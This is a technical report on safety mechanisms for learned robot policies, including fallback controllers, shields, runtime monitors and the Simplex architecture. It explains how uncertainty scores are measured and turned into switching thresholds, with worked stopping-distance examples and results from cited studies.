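# Uncertainty-triggered fallback controllers and safety shields for learned robot policies

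## Four ways to keep a learned robot policy safe

A robot's controller is the software that decides, many times a second, what the motors do next. For decades engineers wrote controllers by hand, using equations that describe how the machine moves. Many robots now use a learned policy instead, which is a controller, usually a neural network, that maps the robot's observations to actions. It learns this mapping by imitating demonstrations or by trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning). The largest learned policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Learned policies can do things that nobody knows how to program by hand, but they also fail in unexpected ways, and a failure in a fifty-kilogram robot can injure someone.

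Four mechanisms can help keep a learned robot policy safe. An uncertainty-triggered fallback controller is a simpler, more conservative controller that takes over when the policy's uncertainty score gets too high. A safety shield checks each action before it reaches the motors and blocks unsafe ones. Runtime monitors raise an alarm, and constrained policy optimisation trains the policy to be cautious. The four are easy to confuse because they share components and researchers use the same few words for all of them.

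### Why testing is not enough

It is difficult to rely on testing instead, partly because the conditions a robot meets vary so much. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skill can fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes, and that these can all change at once. A robot that recognises a new cup may still be unable to grip it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) adds that tiny malicious changes to an image, invisible to people, can make a network give a wrong answer with very high confidence.

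Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites this figure as part of the barrier to certifying autonomous control. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, and the count would start again if the network were retrained.

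Tests may also measure the wrong thing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing a model's accuracy, or how much of the network the test inputs exercise, gives limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. A pedestrian detector can score well on a benchmark even though the robot using it approaches the crossing too fast to stop. Roboticists have mostly responded by adding an external safety layer, even to controllers that perform well. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) explains that they do this because sensing is imperfect and small deviations compound.

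### States that are already lost

Any such layer needs a definition of "unsafe", and the natural one turns out to be too weak.

The state of a robot is the set of physical quantities that determine what can happen next, such as its position, its speed and the locations of obstacles. An observation is what the sensors pick up of that state, which may be only part of it. An action is the command sent to the motors. The failure set contains the states that must never occur, such as those in which the robot is touching a pedestrian.

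Suppose a delivery robot is driving along a pavement at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 4/4 = 1 m, but there is an obstacle 0.8 m ahead and no room to swerve. The robot has not hit anything yet, so its state is outside the failure set, but no controller can prevent the collision. Even with the brakes fully on, the robot will reach the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall.

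Safety therefore depends on the recoverable set, the states from which a given fallback controller can still keep the robot out of failure. For a fallback that brakes, these are the states in which the gap to the nearest obstacle exceeds v²/(2a), where v is the robot's speed and a is its braking deceleration. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the "recoverable region" of a braking rover in this way. The required gap grows with the square of the speed, so the delivery robot needs 0.25 m at 1 m/s but 2.25 m at 3 m/s.

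The recoverable set depends on the fallback controller as well as the robot. If the fallback brakes at only 1 m/s² to keep the parcels upright, the robot at 2 m/s needs 2 m to stop instead of 1 m. A fallback that can also steer may recover from states where braking alone would fail. The viability kernel is the largest set of states that any controller could keep safe, and a real fallback usually covers only part of it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that with a weak fallback, the safety layer has to intervene often and confine the system to a smaller region.

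Timing also matters because controllers act in steps. Phan and colleagues call an action unrecoverable if, within one time step, it would take the system to a state from which the backup can no longer guarantee safety. Suppose the delivery robot decides ten times a second and is 1.1 m from an obstacle. If it holds its speed for one more step, it ends up 0.9 m away but still needs 1 m to stop, so that action is unrecoverable. If it brakes during the step, it ends up 0.91 m away at 1.8 m/s and needs only 0.81 m. The robot therefore has to brake during this step, even though its current gap is longer than its stopping distance.

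All of this assumes that the robot's estimate of its state is right. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, predicts a clear path, and discovers the error too late to stop. The robot fails because it misjudges the gap to the obstacle, even though its stopping distance is known.

### The four mechanisms on one robot

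With an uncertainty-triggered fallback, the delivery robot computes an uncertainty score alongside each action, for instance by measuring how much several copies of the network disagree. When the score crosses a threshold, the fallback controller takes over and brings the robot to a gentle stop. If it starts to snow and the training data contained no snow, the score rises and the robot stops, even if the nearest obstacle is 15 m away. The rule doesn't account for stopping distance, so the fallback can also trigger too late. If the score rises only when the obstacle is 0.8 m away, the fallback controller takes over when it can no longer prevent a collision.

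A shield uses a model of the robot's physics to check the actions the policy proposes. If the policy proposes holding 2 m/s at a gap of 1.1 m, the shield predicts that the next state will be outside the recoverable set and substitutes braking. Some shields make the smallest change that restores safety, often using a barrier function (a formula that scores how close the state is to the edge of the safe region). Snow doesn't affect a shield as long as the obstacle positions it receives are correct, but if snow hides the obstacle, the shield will allow the action that leads to a collision.

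A runtime monitor checks the system as it runs and raises an alarm, but does not choose actions. It might track the uncertainty score, the gap to obstacles, or both, and message a remote operator when something looks wrong. Whether this makes the robot safer depends on who responds and how fast. If the operator takes two seconds to respond, the robot travels 4 m before it starts braking and another 1 m before it stops, so the alarm has to come at least 5 m from the obstacle.

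Constrained policy optimisation addresses safety during training. Each collision or near miss incurs a cost, and the algorithm looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost below a set limit. The resulting policy may well slow down near doorways. Nothing extra runs on the robot after training. Because the limit applies to an average over the situations met in training, it does not guarantee safety in any particular situation, such as a child stepping out from behind a van.

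### Three questions that separate them

The mechanisms differ in what evidence triggers them, what the intervention does, and when it acts.

| Mechanism | Triggering evidence | Intervention | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-triggered fallback | The policy's competence, through an uncertainty score | Replaces the policy with the fallback controller | During operation, when the score crosses a threshold |
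| Shield | Physical danger, through a predicted next state | Blocks, replaces or modifies an action | At every step, before the motors receive the command |
| Runtime monitor | Either | Warns | During operation, but with no effect until someone or something responds |
| Constrained policy optimisation | Safety costs incurred in training | Shapes the policy | Before deployment |

The evidence column probably matters most. A policy is more likely to do something dangerous in unfamiliar conditions, but uncertainty and danger can also occur separately. A robot may be highly uncertain in an empty car park, or confident as it drives into a glass door.

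The difference between warning about an action and replacing it matters when nobody can act on the warning. Hobbs and colleagues describe a training flight over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor radioed three times from another aircraft. These warnings were correct, but the pilot could not act on them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier, saved the pilot by rolling the wings level and pulling up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

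### The Simplex architecture

That system surrounds a controller that nobody can verify, in this case a human, with a monitor, a switch and a trusted backup manoeuvre. Engineers call this pattern runtime assurance. Its original form, the Simplex architecture, grew out of a problem with factory software.

In the early 1990s, plants were rejecting better control programs because the last change to the code had halted production. The usual protection, having several computers vote on each output, did not help with upgrades. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) observed in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* that upgrading a minority of the computers changes nothing, while upgrading the majority lets a single bug bring the system down. They proposed running old and new software side by side and requiring both to meet the same specification, but not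 to agree on every output. They also divided a plant's states into operational, hazardous and "mishap" states, an early version of the idea that a system can be in trouble before it enters the failure set.

The best-known statement of this approach is Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, sums up its architecture as a switch between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) retells his sorting example, in which engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. A quick check then tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow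 program sorts the list, so the output is correct no matter what the fast program does.

A robot is harder, because there is often no way to check whether a command is "correct". Sha's approach was to check the state that the command would lead to. The system rejects the command if the simple controller might not be able to stabilise that state, and accepts it otherwise. His example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller is based on control laws from the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years.

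Neural networks fitted the role of the untrusted controller well, but in the traditional design the backup kept control for good once it took over. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues added hand-back, the return of control to the learned policy, and retrained the network while the backup was driving. Their pendulum experiment compared two versions of training. In one, the backup replaced each unrecoverable action and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for the action it had proposed. When tested from 1,000 random starting states, the networks trained on replacements produced unrecoverable actions in every run, and the penalised networks produced them in none. A policy may not learn to avoid unrecoverable actions if the backup always replaces them during training.

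*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks at run time can replace an advance proof that the backup controller is safe, so even the backup can be a neural network.

The closest match to the running example is a parcel robot for a 2 m wide pavement, which may stray at most 1 m from its path. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) paired a reinforcement-learning controller with a simple path follower and simulated both on a course with sharp corners. Alone, the learned controller strayed up to 1.375 m, and a deliberately undertrained version up to 2.753 m. Inside Simplex, these maximums fell to 0.708 m and 0.936 m. However, Simplex slowed the robot from 0.73 to 0.49 m/s with the fully trained controller, partly because the backup kept control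 for at least 12.45 seconds each time it took over.

The 0.936 m deviation was larger than the worst deviation found in nearly 1.2 million simulations of the backup, which was 0.681 m. Those simulations used random paths that did not include corners this sharp. The deviation stayed within the limit, but the analysis of the backup had relied on incomplete testing, which is also a reason people distrust learned policies.

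This form of Simplex switches to the fallback when the system's physical state becomes dangerous. Nesti and colleagues tested it on a rover and a pendulum, and left triggers based on uncertainty estimates to future work. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) had already combined a fallback with such a trigger. When an anomaly signal shows that the robot's estimate of its own state has become unreliable, control passes to a fallback that uses only the measurements that are still trustworthy. Because a naive fallback can create hazards, the method also restricts normal operation so that the fallback remains feasible throughout. For the delivery robot, that would mean always keeping enough room to stop.

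### One mechanism, many names

Terminology varies across this literature. Hobbs and colleagues devote a sidebar to the other names for runtime assurance (RTA), describe it as a safety filter, and note that reinforcement-learning researchers often call it a "shield" when it operates during training. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) treats Simplex as one type of "RTA filter". A University of Illinois lecture, *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, calls the simple half of Simplex the "fallback" subsystem.

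"Safety filter" has the broadest range of uses. *Safety with Agency* (2025) uses it for any supervisory scheme that monitors a system and adjusts its planned actions when necessary. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a safety filter consists of a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule, whether the rule replaces the action or only adjusts it. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies the term even to a supervisor that abandons the trip and brings the car to a safe stop. The meaning of "monitor" also varies. Nesti and colleagues use a runtime monitor that also decides which controller is in charge. In *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026), the "failure set" includes situations where failure has not yet happened but is unavoidable, so the delivery robot at 0.8 m would already be in it.

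The rest of this report uses the following definitions. A shield checks every proposed action against a safety rule and a model of the robot, and blocks, replaces or changes the unsafe ones. A safety filter is a shield that changes the action as little as safety allows. A runtime monitor only raises an alarm. The fallback controller is the conservative controller that takes over, whatever caused the switch. Runtime assurance is the combination of monitor, switch and trusted backup. The failure set contains only states in which the robot has actually failed. The robot at 0.8 m is in neither the failure set nor the recoverable set.

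## How uncertainty is measured and turned into a switch

An uncertainty-triggered fallback needs a score that rises when the learned policy is likely to go wrong, and a threshold at which the fallback controller takes over. However, a policy can be uncertain for several reasons, not all of which justify a switch.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real ambiguity. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018) explain in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* that unlimited data would remove epistemic uncertainty, but only unlimited sensing would remove aleatoric uncertainty.

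Suppose the delivery robot meets a lamp post in the middle of the pavement. Half the people who demonstrated the route steered left and half steered right, so a well-trained policy proposes each direction half the time. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and it is harmless here because both directions are safe. If snow covers the pavement and the training data contained no snow, the policy's steering is a guess, and the uncertainty is epistemic.

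To separate the two, imagine training many copies of the policy on the same data. The variance of the proposed action a then splits into two parts, a formula that Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply to VLA models:

Var(a) = E_θ[Var(a | θ)] + Var_θ[E(a | θ)]

Here θ is the weights of one copy. The term E_θ[Var(a | θ)] measures aleatoric uncertainty as the average variance of actions within a copy. The term Var_θ[E(a | θ)] measures epistemic uncertainty as the variance between the copies' average actions.

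Suppose steering left counts as −1 and steering right as +1. At the lamp post, every copy proposes each direction half the time, so the variance within each copy is 1 and every copy's average is 0. In the snow, half the copies might always steer left and the other half always right. The variance within each copy is then 0, but the averages of −1 and +1 have a variance of 1. The total variance is 1 in both situations, so a switch based on it would either stop the robot at every lamp post or let it drive on in the snow.

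Many VLA models generate actions by flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of movements. One way to measure such a model's uncertainty is to run it several times with different noise and see how much the actions vary. Lee and Har argue that this mostly measures aleatoric uncertainty, because the weights never change. They instead kept the noise the same, made four copies of the VLA model π0.5 with small random changes to the weights, and compared them with the original.

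They tested both scores on simulated tasks in which objects had moved from their usual places. They compared the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance. On one group of tasks, changing the weights was only slightly better than changing the noise (0.961 against 0.943). On another, changing the weights reached 0.640, while changing the noise did no better than chance (0.484).

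### What the score is about

The delivery robot can be uncertain about the state it perceives, for example when glare hides an obstacle. It can also be uncertain about which action to take, or about the dynamics, meaning how its body will respond to a command, for example when it is driving on ice. If it uses a learned estimate of how close it is to danger, that estimate can be wrong too.

An unfamiliar scene may not affect the task, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar observations can interrupt a robot that is doing fine. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compared two such detectors with a score based on disagreement about actions. The tests included a real robot arm working with fruit or a pan added to the background. The action score correctly raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and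 54% for the observation detectors.

Measuring uncertainty about dynamics requires a separate model that predicts the result of each action. *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compares each prediction with the next sensor readings and treats a large gap as a sign that the physics has changed. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses uncertainty about safety itself, using a learned function that estimates how close the robot is to failure. The method adjusts the switching threshold while the robot runs, based on how wrong the function's recent predictions were.

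### Ensembles, dropout and softmax entropy

An ensemble is the most direct way to approximate the "many copies" in the formula. Engineers train several networks for the same task, with different random starting weights and often different parts of the data. On the robot, every network receives the same observation, and the score is the variance of their proposed actions. Training makes these actions similar in situations with plenty of demonstrations, but they can differ in situations with none.

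Römer and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained VLA model several times, with the data in a different order each time, because training several large models from scratch would take too much compute. Their score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), measures how much the resulting models disagree at each step of refining noise into an action. On the real robot, two models reached a balanced accuracy of 73% (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) and added 89 milliseconds to each decision. Four models reached 78% but added 251 milliseconds.

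Monte Carlo dropout gets many variants out of one network. Dropout randomly switches off connections during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this while the robot operates. The same observation passes through the network perhaps 30 times, each time with different connections off, and the spread of the outputs is the uncertainty score. Lee and Har point out that this method is poorly suited to pretrained VLA models that were not trained with dropout.

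Lee, Saigol and Theodorou built an early uncertainty switch for a network trained to imitate a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the physics. When the uncertainty score exceeded a threshold, the system returned control to that controller. An earlier system, DropoutDAgger, used a hand-picked threshold, but they found theirs with reinforcement learning. They rewarded finishing the task and each time step the network spent in control. Without the second reward, the search would have settled on a threshold of zero, which leaves the model predictive controller in charge all the time.

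In simulation, their switch recovered a balancing pole after the cart's mass suddenly changed, and steered a small rally car around an obstacle absent from its training data. But they acknowledge that the car's uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal". The rule described earlier for the delivery robot has the same weakness, since a correct alarm can still come too late for the robot to stop.

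Softmax entropy takes less computation because it needs only one pass through one network. It applies to networks that choose from a list of options and give each a probability p_k. The score is H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, often divided by the logarithm of the number of options so that it runs from 0 to 1. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for left, straight and right give a score of 0.36, while 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 give 0.98. The score does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and flow-based VLA models do not output the probabilities it requires.

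### Distance from the training data

Another approach measures how far the current observation is from anything in the training data, without using the copies. It compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent its input internally, rather than raw images, because a small change in light alters every pixel.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) adds a small scoring head to a trained VLA policy. The head stores the policy's embeddings of the training demonstrations, computed in a single pass. For a new observation, it computes a similarity k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²) to each stored embedding, where d is the distance between the two embeddings and ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. It then combines the similarities into a variance between 0 and 1, which is the uncertainty score. With a single stored observation,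 the score is 1 − k²/(1 + λ), where λ is a small constant such as 0.001. At that value of λ, an exact match scores about 0.001, an observation at distance ℓ scores 0.63, and one at distance 2ℓ scores 0.98.

The faster head scored 500 starting situations for SmolVLA, a small VLA model, in 0.8 minutes on a graphics processor, nearly 50 times as fast as a two-policy VFD ensemble, which took 38.8 minutes. A second head, which reads the part of the network that generates actions, took 8.9 minutes. Neither head requires training a second policy.

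The heads were also about as accurate as the ensemble. Across ten simulated household tasks, the faster head's scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with failure, against 0.75 for VFD. But counting the training demonstrations for each task gave 0.82, so this test mostly measures how well a score separates practised tasks from new ones. Keller and colleagues also tested how well the scores predicted which attempts at the same task would fail. The AUROC was only 0.57 and 0.61 for the two heads and 0.55 for VFD.

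Distance can also miss a dangerous change or react to a harmless one. When Keller and colleagues shifted the reported position of the robot's hand by 3 cm, the faster head detected the shift no better than chance. Mild image noise raised the score of a head that reads the wrist camera, although the policy succeeded as often as before. They worked only in simulation and handed difficult cases to a stronger policy before the task began, so nobody yet knows how well these heads would work as a switch in the middle of a movement.

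CoMP, the method in *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026), keeps the idea of varying the weights but also needs only one trained policy. It estimates which values of the last layer's weights would fit the training data and calculates how that range affects the final action. It corrects an error in an earlier method, BayesDiff, which treated the weights as if they varied independently at each refinement step. Suppose each of T steps contributes an error with standard deviation 1/T. Independent errors would have a total variance of T × 1/T² = 1/T, but errors that all come from the same wrong weights add up directly, giving a variance of 1. With 100 steps, BayesDiff's estimate in this example would be a hundredth of the true variance. On three simulated tasks, BayesDiff recovered 6% to 23% of the reference variance, while CoMP came within 0.2% of it.

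CoMP is slow, however. The better of its two versions took 1.85 seconds per decision on π0.5, and every add-on estimator that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues timed took at least half a second. A delivery robot moving at 2 m/s covers a metre in half a second, which is its entire stopping distance. The comparison did not include Keller's heads, which may be more realistic for a moving robot.

### Setting the threshold

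The uncertainty score changes from moment to moment, so engineers first have to decide how to summarise it over a run. Averaging is risky because, as Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, uncertainty can stay low for most of a failing run and spike only briefly near the point of failure, and the average hides that spike. They take the maximum over a sliding window instead.

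Designers can then set the threshold from successful runs. For example, to limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs, they can record the highest score in each of 19 such runs and use the 18th smallest as the threshold. If the next successful run resembles the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/20, or 10%. In general, with n successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest of the recorded scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

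This method, called conformal calibration, limits false alarms however bad the score is, but it doesn't ensure that the score detects failures. A score made of random numbers would meet the same 10% limit on false alarms and miss about 90% of failures.

Limiting the rate of missed failures requires examples of failure. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, showed how to keep the share of unsafe situations that raise no alarm below ε with as few as 1/ε examples. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that with N unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate that calibration can enforce is 1/(N + 1). Its quadcopter experiment had 25 unsafe runs, which puts the lowest enforceable miss rate at 3.8%. Enforcing a miss rate of one in a thousand would take 999 unsafe runs, which is hardly practical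 outside a simulator.

Both guarantees depend on new runs resembling the old ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons this assumption fails on a real robot: conditions change, hardware wears, sensors drift, and readings taken close together in time are not independent. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains that changing the policy also violates the assumption, because the new policy visits different states. A threshold from the old policy's runs is therefore not directly valid for the new one. A team that retrains its policy every week would have to recalibrate each time or add a safety margin for the difference.

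Kumar and colleagues set the threshold for their dynamics score on stored data, and in normal operation it fired on more than 98% of time steps. Prediction errors were five to ten times larger when the robot was running than on the stored data, because each state followed from the one before. A short calibration run of 300 steps brought the firing rate below 1%.

### A complete switch: SAFE-CHEM

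In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) built all these parts into a robot arm for chemistry laboratories. The arm has to lift a vial or beaker, move it between instruments, or insert a vial into a rack.

1. For each task, software expands ten human demonstrations into 4,000 simulated ones. Up to 15 networks each learn from a random quarter of them.
2. Fifty times a second, every network proposes an action with seven components. The robot carries out the average.
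3. The system computes the variance of each component across the networks.
4. Each component has its own threshold, taken from the variances recorded in successful runs. Jones and colleagues tried the 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles.
5. The system flags a component when its variance has reached the threshold at least eight times within a window of nine or ten steps.
6. If it flags more than two components, a rule-based backup controller takes over and completes the task.

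Much of the detector's accuracy comes from the sliding window. With the threshold at the 0.90 quantile, a tenth of time steps in successful runs exceed it by design, which is about five per second for each component. When a single high reading was enough to flag a component, the detector had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms) of 0.67. An alarm that always fired would get the same score if half the runs failed. Requiring eight high readings raised the detector's score to between 0.87 and 0.91 but added a delay of roughly 0.15 seconds. Jones and colleagues tuned these settings by trial on successful and failed runs, so the switch has no conformal guarantee.

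Switching improved the success rate for every ensemble tested. The table shows each arrangement's best simulation result, averaged over three sets of 100 attempts.

| Task | Single network | Best ensemble alone | Best ensemble with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 75.7% | 93.0% | 99.3% |
| Pick and place | 67.7% | 83.0% | 98.3% |
| Insertion | 21.3% | 55.0% | 68.0% |

Jones and colleagues do not report how often the backup would succeed on its own, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the uncertainty score. If the backup nearly always succeeds, even switching at random would help. Insertion, the hardest task, went best with the lowest threshold, at which control passes to the backup most often.

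Jones and colleagues measured safety separately from success, counting a violation whenever the robot dropped an object or tilted it by more than 45 degrees. In the insertion task, using an ensemble reduced violations, but adding the switch did not. A vial released at a slight angle toppled out of the rack, and the backup could not undo that. Sometimes a vial sat badly in the rack but the variance never reached the threshold. In the lifting task, the switch occasionally came at a bad moment and the backup knocked the object over. The team also ran the system on a real arm, but reports no success rates for it.

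### When the score is good enough to use

An uncertainty switch is useful only if high uncertainty scores tend to go with mistakes. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, tested when this holds. They used networks that recognise human activities from sensor recordings. The system acted on a network's answer when its uncertainty was low and deferred to a fallback when it was high. They compared seven uncertainty scores: four based on softmax probabilities, two on Monte Carlo dropout and one on a three-network ensemble.

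The same network was trained on between 5% and 70% of the data, three times for each amount, to produce models of varying quality. Uncertainty counted as useful once all three networks trained on the same amount of data showed a reliably positive correlation between uncertainty and error, and that correlation varied little between them. The accuracy at which this happened depended on the dataset.

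| Dataset | Activities | Accuracy of the main model | Accuracy at which uncertainty became useful | AUROC for detecting new activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGO4D | 7 | 63.5% | about 58% | 0.35 |
| iAssist | 8 | 96.5% | about 70% | 0.49 |
| GTEA | 20 | 46% | about 33% | 0.42 |

Below these levels, a network's uncertainty was a poor predictor of where it made mistakes. A weak policy therefore makes more errors and has an uncertainty score that is worse at detecting them. The minimum level varies by task, so each team has to find the one for its own.

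Above that level, the choice of score hardly mattered. On EGO4D, the researchers set the thresholds so that every method acted equally often, then compared each method's decisions with those of plain softmax entropy. The other six methods agreed with it on whether to act or defer in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases. Moving the threshold had a much larger effect. The network was wrong 36.5% of the time when it acted on everything, but 19.9% of the time when it acted only on the tenth of cases where it was most confident. Replacing softmax entropy with another softmax score changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

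The EGO4D result probably does not extend to vision-language-action (VLA) models. Keller and colleagues compared nine scores on the same VLA policies, and the rank correlations with failure ranged from −0.14 to 0.77. Choosing an activity from a short list is much simpler than generating a movement, and the EGO4D comparison used only activities the network had trained on.

When Gaus and colleagues left a fifth of the activities out of training, the softmax score was no better than chance at detecting them. On EGO4D, the network gave its top answer an average probability of 0.738 for unknown activities and 0.663 for known ones. The new activities probably looked enough like familiar ones for the network to assign them to the nearest match. Detection improved to 0.67 when the omitted activities were the rarest ones, but engineers cannot count on new activities being so distinct. A delivery robot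 that relies on this kind of score might treat a child on a scooter as an ordinary pedestrian and report high confidence.

The robot part of the study is a minimal simulation in which a robot chooses left, straight or right to get through a passage. An arithmetic rule turns the seven activity labels into these three moves, so the moves are unrelated to the activities. As the robot acted on its own more often, its collision rate rose from 7.2% to 35.2%. When the researchers held autonomy at about 40%, the four main scores led to almost the same collision rate. This supports the finding about thresholds, but it is weak evidence of how a physical robot would behave.

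### What acting and deferring cost

Where to put the threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with an unnecessary stop. Gaus and colleagues express the average cost of a decision as

J = C_err · Risk · Cov + C_def · (1 − Cov)

Cov is coverage, the share of decisions that the learned policy carries out itself. Risk is the error rate among those decisions, C_err is the cost of an error, and C_def is the cost of deferring. We set C_def to 1 and use the EGO4D figures.

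| Policy | Error costs 2 | Error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 2 × 0.365 × 1 = 0.73 | 10 × 0.365 × 1 = 3.65 |
| Act on the most confident 10% | 2 × 0.199 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.94 | 10 × 0.199 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.10 |
| Always defer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If an error is twice as bad as a deferral, the robot should always act, even though it is wrong more than a third of the time. If an error is ten times as bad, acting selectively is much better than always acting, but still worse than leaving the learned policy switched off.

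The reason follows from the formula. Always deferring costs C_def, so acting is worthwhile only if C_err · Risk · Cov + C_def · (1 − Cov) is less than C_def. This simplifies to

Risk < C_def / C_err

With a cost ratio of 10, the error rate among executed decisions must be below 10%, so the 19.9% for the most confident tenth on EGO4D is too high. With a ratio of 2, the error rate only has to be below 50%. Of the three options in the table, acting on everything has the lowest cost up to a ratio of about 2.6, acting on the most confident tenth does from there to about 5, and always deferring does above that. Thresholds not in the table might do better still. For a robot whose errors can injure someone, the ratio could be in the thousands, and the error rate would then have to be below 0.1%.

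The formula also assumes a fixed penalty for deferring and a fallback that never fails. In the simulation, collisions rose substantially when Gaus and colleagues replaced a fallback that waited safely with one that drove straight ahead, so how well the threshold works depends on the fallback controller.

### Different responses to different causes

In the methods described so far, a high uncertainty score always leads to the same response. Kumar and colleagues argue that the response should depend on the cause of the uncertainty. The delivery robot needs a better picture if its camera is noisy, and it needs to move more gently if the pavement is icy.

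TRIAGE computes two scores. The first measures what the paper calls aleatoric uncertainty: how far the current sensor readings are from those in normal operation, adjusted for how the readings usually vary together. When this score is high, the system cleans up the observation and leaves the action unchanged. The second score measures epistemic uncertainty. Five networks predict the next sensor readings, and the score is the gap between their average prediction and the actual readings. The networks train on both clean and noisy inputs so that sensor noise alone does not raise this score much. When this score is high, the system keeps the observation and reduces the action by 30%.

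TRIAGE's labels are looser than the definitions at the start of this section. For example, snow would also produce unusual readings, and TRIAGE would treat the robot's uncertainty as sensor noise even though it came from missing data.

Kumar and colleagues tested the system on a simulated arm that had to lift a cube, with 1,000 attempts in each condition. They compared it with a version that applied both responses whenever either score was high.

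| Condition | No intervention | Both responses | Matched response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100.0% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Noisy sensors | 63.8% | 80.6% | 94.2% |
| Cube twice as heavy | 72.4% | 70.1% | 84.2% |
| Noise and heavy cube | 44.6% | 59.4% | 80.4% |

With the heavy cube, applying both responses was worse than doing nothing. The system kept adjusting sensor readings that were already accurate, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of gentler movements. With a smaller increase in mass or a change in friction, applying both was also worse than doing nothing, by two to three percentage points.

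The gains under sensor noise are probably larger than a real robot would see. To clean up an observation, the system takes the simulator's true state, generates five new noisy readings from it and averages them. A real robot can't access the true state, so it would need a filter that works from the noisy readings alone.

Reducing every action by the same proportion can also be dangerous in other tasks. Lifting a cube more gently is usually harmless, but braking more gently lengthens the stopping distance. If the delivery robot brakes at 1.4 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², it needs 1.43 m to stop from 2 m/s instead of 1 m.

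## What makes a fallback controller safe to switch to

A good uncertainty score can show when a learned policy has become unreliable, but switching only helps if the fallback controller can still prevent a failure. The robot must therefore be inside the fallback's recoverable set whenever a switch might happen.

### Leaving room for the switch

At 2 m/s the delivery robot needs 1 m to stop, so an alarm 0.8 m from an obstacle comes too late, even if the alarm is correct and the fallback works as designed. At 1.7 m/s the same alarm would come in time, because the robot would need only 0.72 m to stop.

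Detecting a problem also takes time. The sliding window in SAFE-CHEM added roughly 0.15 seconds, and a controller that acts ten times a second can add another 0.1. If t is the total delay before the fallback takes over, the gap at the moment the problem appears has to exceed

v·t + v²/(2a)

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, the delivery robot travels 0.5 m before it starts braking, so it needs 1.5 m in total.

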